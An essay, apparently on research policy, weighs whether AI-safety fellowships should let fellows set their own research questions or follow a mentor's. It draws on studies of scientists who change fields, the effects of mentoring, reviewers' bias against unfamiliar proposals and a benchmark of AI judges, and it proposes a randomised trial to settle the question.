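Following up complete cohorts would correct for this. That is possible for 2023 because Nora and Dusan's list names all 18 fellows and describes their projects. It includes Urte Laukaityte's study of memory in artificial systems and Brady Pelkey's comparison of causal accounts of agency, which have both had much less publicity than Weil's paper. Someone could ask each fellow where their question came from, who changed it, and whether anyone has used the answer.

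## Studies of scientists who change fields or leave their mentors' topics

Large databases of scientific work reduce the problem of remembering only successes, because they include papers that hardly anyone cited. Researchers have used them to follow scientists who moved to new topics, trained under particular mentors or won particular kinds of funding. These scientists mostly chose their own topics and mentors, so those who moved may differ in unmeasured ways from those who stayed. But the samples are far larger than any fellowship could provide.

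### What it costs to move

In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers had moved from their earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals a new paper cites with those its author had cited before. For example, a geneticist who starts citing mostly machine-learning research has made a large pivot. The larger the pivot, the less impact the work had on average, and this held across nearly all of science.

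People may change direction because their old work is going badly, which would make pivots look more harmful than they are. Hill and colleagues therefore also examined events that pushed or pulled researchers into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a penalty. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version, praises the data but raises other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also thought the paper paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting.

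If the penalty comes from moving away from earlier work, a fixed list of machine-learning projects could increase it. A biologist who takes a mentor's question about language models moves further than one who applies population genetics to a neural network. The penalty therefore does not clearly favour steering, even though newcomers need help.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studies doctoral applicants who were changing discipline, a group nearer to many fellows in career stage. Admissions committees were less likely to accept them than other applicants. The difference was about three-quarters smaller when one of the applicant's referees published in the new discipline. Those who enrolled were less likely than other students to graduate, and no more likely to have exceptional success with publications or citations.

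The committees' doubts about newcomers were probably at least partly justified, because the newcomers they admitted did no better than their classmates. If the committees had simply been prejudiced, those newcomers would have been unusually strong and should have done better. The evidence about referees is only suggestive, because an applicant who knows someone in the new discipline may already have worked in it. Still, it fits what employers told MATS about the value of a trusted colleague's recommendation.

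Established scientists will change direction for money, but only for large sums. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder of biomedical research, invited applications on specific diseases, populations or methods. The study covered 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2–3 million. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in the Marginal Revolution economics blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

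In the published abstract, Myers omits that figure and says only that a small change of direction requires a substantial amount of money. Myers adds that the extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants. The 2018 version found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal, so this part of the result seems sensitive to how the analysis was done. The estimates also depend on a model of how scientists decide whether to apply, and the NIH doesn't pick its topics at random.

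PIBBSS paid its London fellows $12,000 for three months, and some fellows in earlier years had moved from studying ants to studying language models. This doesn't contradict Myers's estimate, because an NIH grant has to pay for a laboratory, whereas fellows are volunteers who can return to their old field when the fellowship ends. The estimate is more relevant to a biologist's later decision about whether to leave biology for good.

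The NIH calls also show that a funder can choose the subject and still attract good people. But the NIH named an area and let scientists propose the project, which is much looser steering than Vanessa Kosoy's list. The benefit Myers reports came from who applied, so it doesn't show that the NIH chose better topics than the scientists would have.

### When outsiders do well

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) seems at first to contradict the pivot penalty. Shi and Evans built a model to predict which keywords would appear together in future papers and which journals those papers would cite together. Their data included about 20 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. A paper counted as surprising if the model had given its combination of keywords or cited journals a low probability.

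They also measured the average distance between where a paper's authors had published before and the journal that published the new paper. They call publishing far from one's earlier work an "expedition". Biomedical papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. Expeditions predicted success better than having authors with varied careers or a team drawn from several fields.

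That success rate is about 35%, so even most of these papers were not hits. Every paper in the analysis had also passed peer review. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 ordinary projects are published but only 20 of every 100 expeditions are. At hit rates of 10% and 35% respectively, each group produces seven hits. Expeditions lose their advantage if they are published less than 29% as often as ordinary projects, and nobody knows the true figure. Shi and Evans suspect that the benefit of surprise depends on the scepticism such work has to survive, and they call for experiments to test whether expeditions cause breakthroughs.

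The result also doesn't show that outsiders do better without an insider's help. The measure averages all the authors' distances from the journal, so adding an insider shortens the expedition by definition. An outsider at 0.8 and an insider at 0.1 average 0.45. The data leave out advisers who aren't listed as authors.

The two findings may be compatible because the studies measured different kinds of distance. Hill and colleagues looked at the literature a researcher draws on, and Shi and Evans looked at the audience the researcher writes for. A physicist who keeps citing physics but publishes in a biology journal has moved very little by the first measure but far by the second. Paul Riechers did something similar when he applied computational mechanics to neural networks. If this explanation is right, outsiders do best when they keep using their own field's methods but write for readers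 in another field.

#### After a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, all still active in research, affected who published in their subfields. It compares 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientist was still alive. After a death, papers by the scientist's former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%, and most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before.

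The increase was concentrated among papers that later became highly cited.

| Long-run citations of the paper | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. The others are more convincing than most correlations in this literature, because the timing of a death, especially a sudden one, has little to do with how promising a subfield is. But they are small in absolute terms. The average subfield had about 3.3 papers a year from non-collaborators, so a rise of 8.6% means one more paper every three or four years.

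The outsiders' choice of topics matters more for fellowships. The number of papers close in subject to the star's own work rose by about 10%, while the number of more distant ones barely changed. Yet the growth came from papers that cited nothing from the subfield, which increased by 14%. The outsiders were mostly bringing ideas from elsewhere to questions that researchers in the subfield already considered important.

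This supports combining the field's questions with the newcomer's methods. These outsiders found their questions without a mentor, so it doesn't show that someone else should choose the question. But they were experienced biomedical researchers who could read the literature and see what was missing, which a philosopher who first heard of AI risk only a few months before a fellowship can't yet do.

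The stars had rarely kept anyone out directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and another three edited a journal. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because challenging a famous figure didn't seem worthwhile. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, compared with 4% for the others. A well-known alignment mentor might similarly discourage fellows from proposing unusual ideas without rejecting any.

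There are two reasons not to treat this as a case against mentors. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere, which reduces the net benefit. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that restricting entry can help a field in its early years, when researchers need shared assumptions to build on. Alignment is young enough for this to apply.

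### Leaving a mentor's topic

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors whose records were nearly identical on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. In each matched group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. Students who had graduated before that prize were 2.1 times as likely to win prizes themselves as students of the other mentors, after adjusting for other differences. Ma and colleagues infer that the future prizewinners passed on a skill that their records didn't yet show.

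The students who did best worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Going from no joint papers to only joint papers lowered the log odds of winning a prize by 1.5, a 78% drop in the odds. If the log odds fall at a constant rate, going from 20% to 50% joint papers would lower the odds by 36%.

This may be weaker evidence for autonomy than it looks, because a long career could itself lower the share of papers a student writes with a mentor. A student who writes five papers with a mentor and then leaves research has a joint share of 100%. Another who writes the same five and then 95 more without the mentor has a share of 5%, and decades longer in which to win a prize. Adjusting for students' citations, as Ma and colleagues did, reduces this problem but can't remove it.

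Brian Uzzi's advice combines the two designs in sequence. He told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that students should absorb a mentor's tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up by working together, and then branch out. The study covers careers in which students had years to learn from a mentor before branching out, so it doesn't show what happens when a student picks an original topic in the first week.

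The same data suggest that evaluating a programme early can be misleading. A comparison of the two groups five years after graduation would have favoured the wrong mentors, because the students of the future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year for about the first ten years, against 37 for the other students, and overtook them only later.

#### Two mentors from different fields

A fellow usually arrives with one mentor's training and then works with another. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, most of them neuroscientists, who had likewise trained under a doctoral supervisor and then a postdoctoral one. They measured how similar the research of each trainee and the two supervisors was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, excluding papers they had written together.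 They counted a trainee as successful if the trainee went on to train at least one student or postdoc, which about 40% did.

Trainees succeeded more often when their two mentors did different kinds of research and their own work resembled both. This finding is the best support in these studies for pairing a biologist with an alignment researcher and expecting the biologist to keep using biology.

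But in a model that included other factors, similarity to the postdoctoral mentor still predicted staying in academia, while similarity to the doctoral supervisor added almost nothing. The postdoctoral mentor's record of training people contributed nearly five times as much to the model's fit as the difference between the two mentors' research. This evidence suggests that a fellow should worry more about whether the mentor is good at training people than about how unusual the pairing is, and should expect to move some way towards the mentor's subject.

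The data come from a website where volunteers record who trained whom, so coverage is uneven. Trainees also choose their postdoctoral mentors, and those who already had something in common with a successful mentor may have been stronger to begin with. The definition of success is an even bigger obstacle here, because a neuroscientist who left academia for an alignment job at Anthropic would count as a failure.

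A larger study suggests that mixed training is also riskier. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, examined more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Having several supervisors was better than having one. But when the supervisors had very different expertise, their students were more likely to later train either many students of their own or none. Wuestman and colleagues think this is because combining unrelated expertise often fails but sometimes produces something new. A programme that pairs people across disciplines should therefore expect more failures than one that doesn't, even if its average result is better.

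### Time to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH. Howard Hughes, a private funder, gives scientists long-term support, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The NIH has shorter review cycles and is less tolerant of projects that don't produce results. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the NIH-funded scientists, and their research moved further into new areas.

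The institute picks people it expects to be exceptional, and it may see promise that doesn't show up in a publication record. The two kinds of funding also differ in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of freedom from the effects of time or tolerance.

A fellow-led fellowship gives fellows the freedom to choose a question but little time to recover if it fails. If a question fails in week six, the fellow has six weeks left to find another, learn enough to work on it and produce something for the closing symposium. A cautious fellow might reasonably prefer the mentor's safer project. The MATS extension and the PIBBSS affiliate programme offer more time, though still less than Howard Hughes does.

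### From whole careers to three months

The studies differ in whom they followed and in what counted as success, which affects how much a fellowship can learn from each.

| Study | People | Measure of success | Design it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | Researchers across science | Mainly citations | Neither, but fellows should keep familiar methods |
| *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* | Doctoral applicants | Admission, graduation, publications | Either, with a mentor from the new field |
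| Myers | NIH applicants | Productivity of grants | Steering towards a broad area |
| Shi and Evans | Authors of published papers | Top 10% by citations | Autonomy |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Established biomedical researchers | Papers and citations | A combination, with the field's questions and the outsider's methods |
| Ma and colleagues | Students over whole careers | Mainly prizes and academy membership | A combination, with the mentor first and independence later |
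| Liénard and colleagues | Life scientists with two mentors | Training others | A combination that leans towards the newer mentor |
| Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso | Accomplished life scientists | High-impact papers | Autonomy, with years of funding |

The most obvious problem with applying these findings to fellows is the difference in how far people moved. In the study of deaths, a subfield contained about 76 papers on average, and a typical star had worked in several of them. An "outsider" could be a colleague in the same department who studied a different yeast gene. Going from evolutionary biology to language models is a much bigger move, and fellows making it have struggled with machine learning. The pivot penalty may well be larger for them, and the surge of excellent work by outsiders may well be smaller.

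Fellowships are also much shorter. Postdoctoral training in the life sciences lasted 4.1 years on average in 2015, according to Liénard and colleagues, so a three-month fellowship is about 6% as long. In a dozen meetings, a mentor can't pass on much tacit knowledge, and a fellow won't absorb enough of the mentor's outlook to need years of independence afterwards. The benefits of a good mentor and the harm of following one too closely are therefore both probably smaller than in these studies.

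Citations and prizes are poor measures of relevance. If a fellow discovers that a safety test used by one AI company doesn't work, the result could matter more than a popular paper but attract few citations. Citations and prizes also tend to go to different kinds of papers. Shi and Evans found that papers drawing on an unusual mix of journals were especially likely to be highly cited, but that Nobel-winning papers drew on a less unusual mix than average. They suggest that disciplines give prizes to surprises they can recognise as their own. Ma and colleagues counted prizes, so they may have missed some of the students who did their best work in another discipline.

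Outsiders do well when they bring their own methods to a question the field already cares about, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to fellowships. Azoulay and colleagues found this directly, and Shi and Evans, using quite different data, describe successful expeditions in much the same terms. The finding also matches the belief-state project and Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown. It doesn't depend on a long career, because it concerns how people choose a project, which every fellow has to do in the first few weeks.

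As with the PIBBSS fellows who worked without mentors, a trial would need far too many people to confirm a modest effect. Outsiders' papers rose by 8.6% after a death. If one design raised fellows' success rate by the same proportion, from 10% to 10.86%, a trial would need about 20,000 fellows in each design for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rise from 10% to 35%, as with the most surprising expeditions, it would need only 43 in each.

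## Can experts judge an outsider's research question?

A mentor who supplies or rejects a research question has to judge it before anybody knows the answer. If mentors can't tell a promising unfamiliar question from a poor one, steering only replaces the fellow's guess with the mentor's. Nobody seems to have tested how well alignment mentors judge questions from biology or philosophy. The closest evidence comes from studies of medical researchers who scored grant proposals and AI safety researchers who compared proposals in their own field.

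### Grant reviewers near and far from the subject

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at a US medical school. The school asked for ideas about diseases of the hormone system and received 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The evaluators were 142 of the school's researchers. Roughly a third had published on these diseases, a third had only written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the subject. Each evaluator scored about 15 randomly chosen proposals for impact on patients, care or research, on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or how anyone else had scored them.

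Funders normally pick reviewers who know the subject, so a low score may come from the proposal or from the kind of reviewer. Boudreau's team assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so a consistent gap in scores between evaluators close to a proposal's subject and those distant from it must come from the distance. The team measured distance by comparing a proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers.

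Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own work. The most distant evaluators gave scores about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones, or 0.9 points higher after adjusting for evaluators who were strict with everybody. This is a large gap, since scores typically varied by about 1.7 points once the researchers removed overall differences between proposals and between evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more flaws. Rivalry is a less likely explanation, because evaluators were not especially harsh on the very closest proposals, and junior and senior evaluators behaved alike.

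If alignment mentors behave the same way, they will judge the biology in a biologist's proposal too leniently and the part about neural networks most harshly. In that case, a mentor's enthusiasm for an unfamiliar question is weak evidence that the question is good, and a second biologist should also read the proposal.

Novelty had the opposite effect. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Scores rose with small amounts of novelty but fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. A straight line through the data puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel, though this is a crude summary because scores rise before they fall.

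The result about novelty is less secure than the one about distance, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. The analysis used 689 of the 2,130 scores and adjusted for factors such as the author's publications, the topic and the proposal's length. Boudreau and colleagues never observed the true quality of any proposal, so they couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average. If reviewers were biased against novelty, a mentor who picks among a fellow's ideas will tend to discard good unusual ones, but if the low scores were deserved, the mentor is keeping the fellow from spending a summer on a weak idea.

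The scores also depended heavily on who evaluated the proposals. Differences between proposals accounted for 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between evaluators for 19%. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the closest experts' scores instead of the average score, a typical proposal moved 32 places out of 150. Two random rankings would differ by about 50 places. A fellow with only one mentor to judge their question is therefore taking a considerable risk. The risk may be greater across disciplines, because everyone in this experiment worked in medicine, and an alignment researcher is much further from the study of ants than these evaluators were from the proposals they scored.

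### How far AI safety researchers agree

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. They first needed reliable human judgements for comparison, and these were hard to get.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each set of three. Each researcher spent 90 minutes alone on 15 proposals and an hour discussing them with a partner, or about ten minutes per proposal. They could change their scores after the discussion.

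Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of other researchers 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Afterwards they matched 49% of the time, so discussion alone didn't improve agreement. But agreement reached 68% for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, and only pairs in which the confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Researchers who hadn't been in the discussion matched the confident researcher's choice in an estimated 77% of these pairs, while the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it in 60%.

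Guessing gives 50%, so these percentages look better than they are. Someone who knew the label for 54 pairs in every 100 and tossed a coin for the other 46 would also score 77% on average. The table shows the other results converted in the same way.

| Judgement | Match | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Any researcher, before discussion | 53% | 6% |
| Strongly confident researcher, after discussion | 68% | 36% |
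| Researchers on the 92 chosen pairs | 77% | 54% |
| Fable 5 on the 92 chosen pairs | 60% | 20% |

The labels are also only opinions. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better and researchers make mistakes independently. Agreement of 77% would then imply that each researcher picks the better proposal about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would imply that they pick it about 62% of the time. But people who learned the field from the same few mentors probably share some mistakes, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well others match that person's taste.

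The 77% figure also comes from easy cases, where somebody was confident and saw a wide gap. A mentor choosing among a fellow's three best ideas will often face closer calls, but can spend much longer than ten minutes on each.

There is no sign that any of the 92 pairs involved ideas from another discipline. Most prompts started from projects that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, in three areas of experimental AI safety:

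- control, which tries to keep a possibly hostile model from doing harm
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it
- scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors

The selection process also favoured AI-written proposals that resembled the human ones. If researchers agree only this much about familiar kinds of work, they will probably agree less about linked genes.

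Baig and colleagues had five AI models rate the proposals, and researchers tended to prefer those rated more novel and less tractable. The correlation between researchers' preferences and the novelty ratings was between 0.36 and 0.51, depending on the model. This is mild evidence against John Wentworth's claim that the field favours tractable problems, though it is easy for a reviewer to prefer a difficult project that someone else will have to do. The result needn't contradict the medical experiment, because the proposals resembled existing work, so most were probably in the range where medical reviewers also rewarded novelty.

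In 17% of 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A mentor can fix these problems with a careful conversation, and they should be more common when the proposal comes from a discipline the mentor has never studied. Talking would help less with the 23% that came from different expectations about how models behave, or the 21% in which researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

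### Whether AI models can choose instead

A mentor who is unsure can't yet rely on AI models to judge instead. Every model that Baig and colleagues tested, except Fable 5, scored within the range expected from guessing, which is about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. Letting the models reason for longer didn't close the gap with the researchers, who scored 77%. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

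Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, tests how well a researcher designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem in AI research and interprets the results. Human experts, 24 in all, provided baselines for its eight tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the best expert's score with less than half as much computing on experiments, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

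*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models research literature up to 2025 and let them choose what to propose. It compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. In blind expert reviews, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. The paper interprets these as weaker directions rather than opportunities people had missed. That may well be right, but the medical experiment suggests that experts may instead mark down whatever is least familiar. Expert reviews alone can't show which explanation is correct, whether the idea comes from a model or a fellow.

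### Insiders' problems and outsiders' methods

Experts may be better at describing a problem than at predicting what will solve it. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea, and specified how accurate it had to be. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. Newton was wrong about the method, but the judges could still test the clock against the accuracy requirement.

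Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, tell this story to introduce their study of a modern equivalent, InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems with a prize for the solution. The study covered 166 problems from 26 companies, most of which had already tried to solve them in their own laboratories. InnoCentive's staff helped each company write a two- or three-page statement that scientists from other fields could understand and that defined an acceptable solution. Outsiders solved 49 of the problems, or 30%.

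In a survey, 320 people who had submitted solutions, 39 of them winners, rated how far the problem was from their own field on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point of distance was associated with 3.3% higher odds of winning, after adjusting for hours worked and other factors. The effect is small, and the estimate is barely significant at the lenient 10% level.

The study is observational, and solvers chose their own problems. A physicist who has no idea how to approach a chemistry problem doesn't appear in the data, so the remaining solvers from distant fields are those who saw a connection. The problems were also ones that specialists had failed to solve, where a different approach is most likely to help. Companies may also have preferred solutions that looked unlike their own failed attempts.

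Still, the result suggests a middle design for fellowships, in which insiders state the problem and how to recognise a solution, and outsiders choose the method. The same combination worked for newcomers who entered biomedical subfields after a leading scientist died. Of the winning solvers, 72.5% based their submission at least partly on a solution that they or someone else had already developed.

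A fellowship can't copy the arrangement exactly. The average InnoCentive problem attracted about 240 readers and ten submissions, and only about one submission in 22 won a prize. This worked for the website because people with nothing to offer didn't enter. A fellowship that assigns a problem to one biologist gets only one attempt at it. It would do better to publish a list of problems before applications open and admit people who can explain why their discipline has a method for one of them.

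Clear criteria are also rare in alignment. A mentor can ask for a training method that reduces flattery on a given test, but AI agents have already beaten experienced researchers at such problems. Nobody can yet write an equally clear test for whether a theory of goals is correct. The middle design seems most useful for problems between these extremes, where a mentor can say what a good answer would let people do but can't reduce it to a score. For example, a mentor could ask a geneticist to find out which unwanted traits rise together in training and predict the next one. The geneticist could approach this with methods no mentor would have suggested.

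### A trial that fellowships could run

Fellowships could test steering directly by accepting people first and deciding at random who sets the question. It would work roughly like this:

1. The programme admits fellows for their ability and general interests, before anyone negotiates a project.
2. Every fellow writes down the question they would choose, and a mentor writes one for the same fellow.
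3. A random draw decides which of the two questions the fellow works on.
4. Both groups get the same number of meetings, the same office and the same technical help.
5. A year or more after the fellowship, judges from alignment and from the fellow's home discipline rate the results without knowing who set the question.

The meetings must be equal, or the trial would compare having a mentor with not having one. The judges wait so that they can see whether anybody has used the work.

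If 30% of projects succeed under one design and 50% under the other, the trial would need about 93 fellows in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 186 people, or between nine and ten cohorts of 20. PIBBSS scheduled two cohorts in 2026, so at that pace the trial would take about five years, plus the wait for the last ratings. A single cohort, with ten fellows in each group, would be nearly as inconclusive as Refine's five participants, because the worse design would match or beat the better one 24% of the time.

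These figures assume that judges always recognise a success. In the medical experiment, two evaluators' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of about 0.2, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Averaging more judges' scores reduces the noise, and using scores instead of a yes-or-no verdict keeps more information. The table shows how many fellows the trial would need if judges of finished projects were as unreliable as those evaluators and the true difference between the designs stayed the same.

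| Judges per project | Fellows in each group | Cohorts of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285 | 29 |
| 3 | 133 | 14 |
| 6 | 95 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Perfectly reliable judges | 57 | 6 |

Finished work should be easier to judge than a six-page proposal, so three or four judges per project might be enough. Six judges for each of 190 projects would mean 1,140 assessments. At two hours each, these would take more than a year of full-time work in total, from people whose time is already scarce.

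Hiding the group from the judges would only partly work, since anyone who reads a paper about linked genes will guess that the biologist chose the subject. The organisers could ask judges to guess the group, then check whether those guesses affected their scores. They should also ask alignment researchers whether the result helps with an alignment problem, and biologists whether the biology is sound. A single average mark would mix these answers with the specialists' tendency to be harsher on their own subject.

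A philosopher with a cherished question may also refuse to enter a draw, so the trial would describe only people willing to work on either kind of question. MATS, with 120 fellows in a single summer, could fill both groups in two rounds, but its applicants choose a mentor's stream before they arrive, and many already know machine learning. Several smaller programmes could instead agree on one procedure and pool their results.

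The trial could also test how well mentors judge fellows' questions. Before the draw, several mentors would score every fellow's own question. Half of the fellows would then pursue their own questions regardless of score, which almost never happens in grant competitions because funders don't pay for the proposals they reject. With 93 fellows in that group, organisers would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a modest correlation of 0.3 between the mentors' scores and the later ratings. If the scores didn't predict the ratings, mentors would have little reason to veto a fellow's question.

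A single programme could try part of this with its next cohort by having three mentors independently score 20 fellows' questions. This would take an afternoon and require no random draw. If the scores showed almost no agreement, the programme shouldn't let any one mentor reject a question alone, though agreement wouldn't prove the mentors right.
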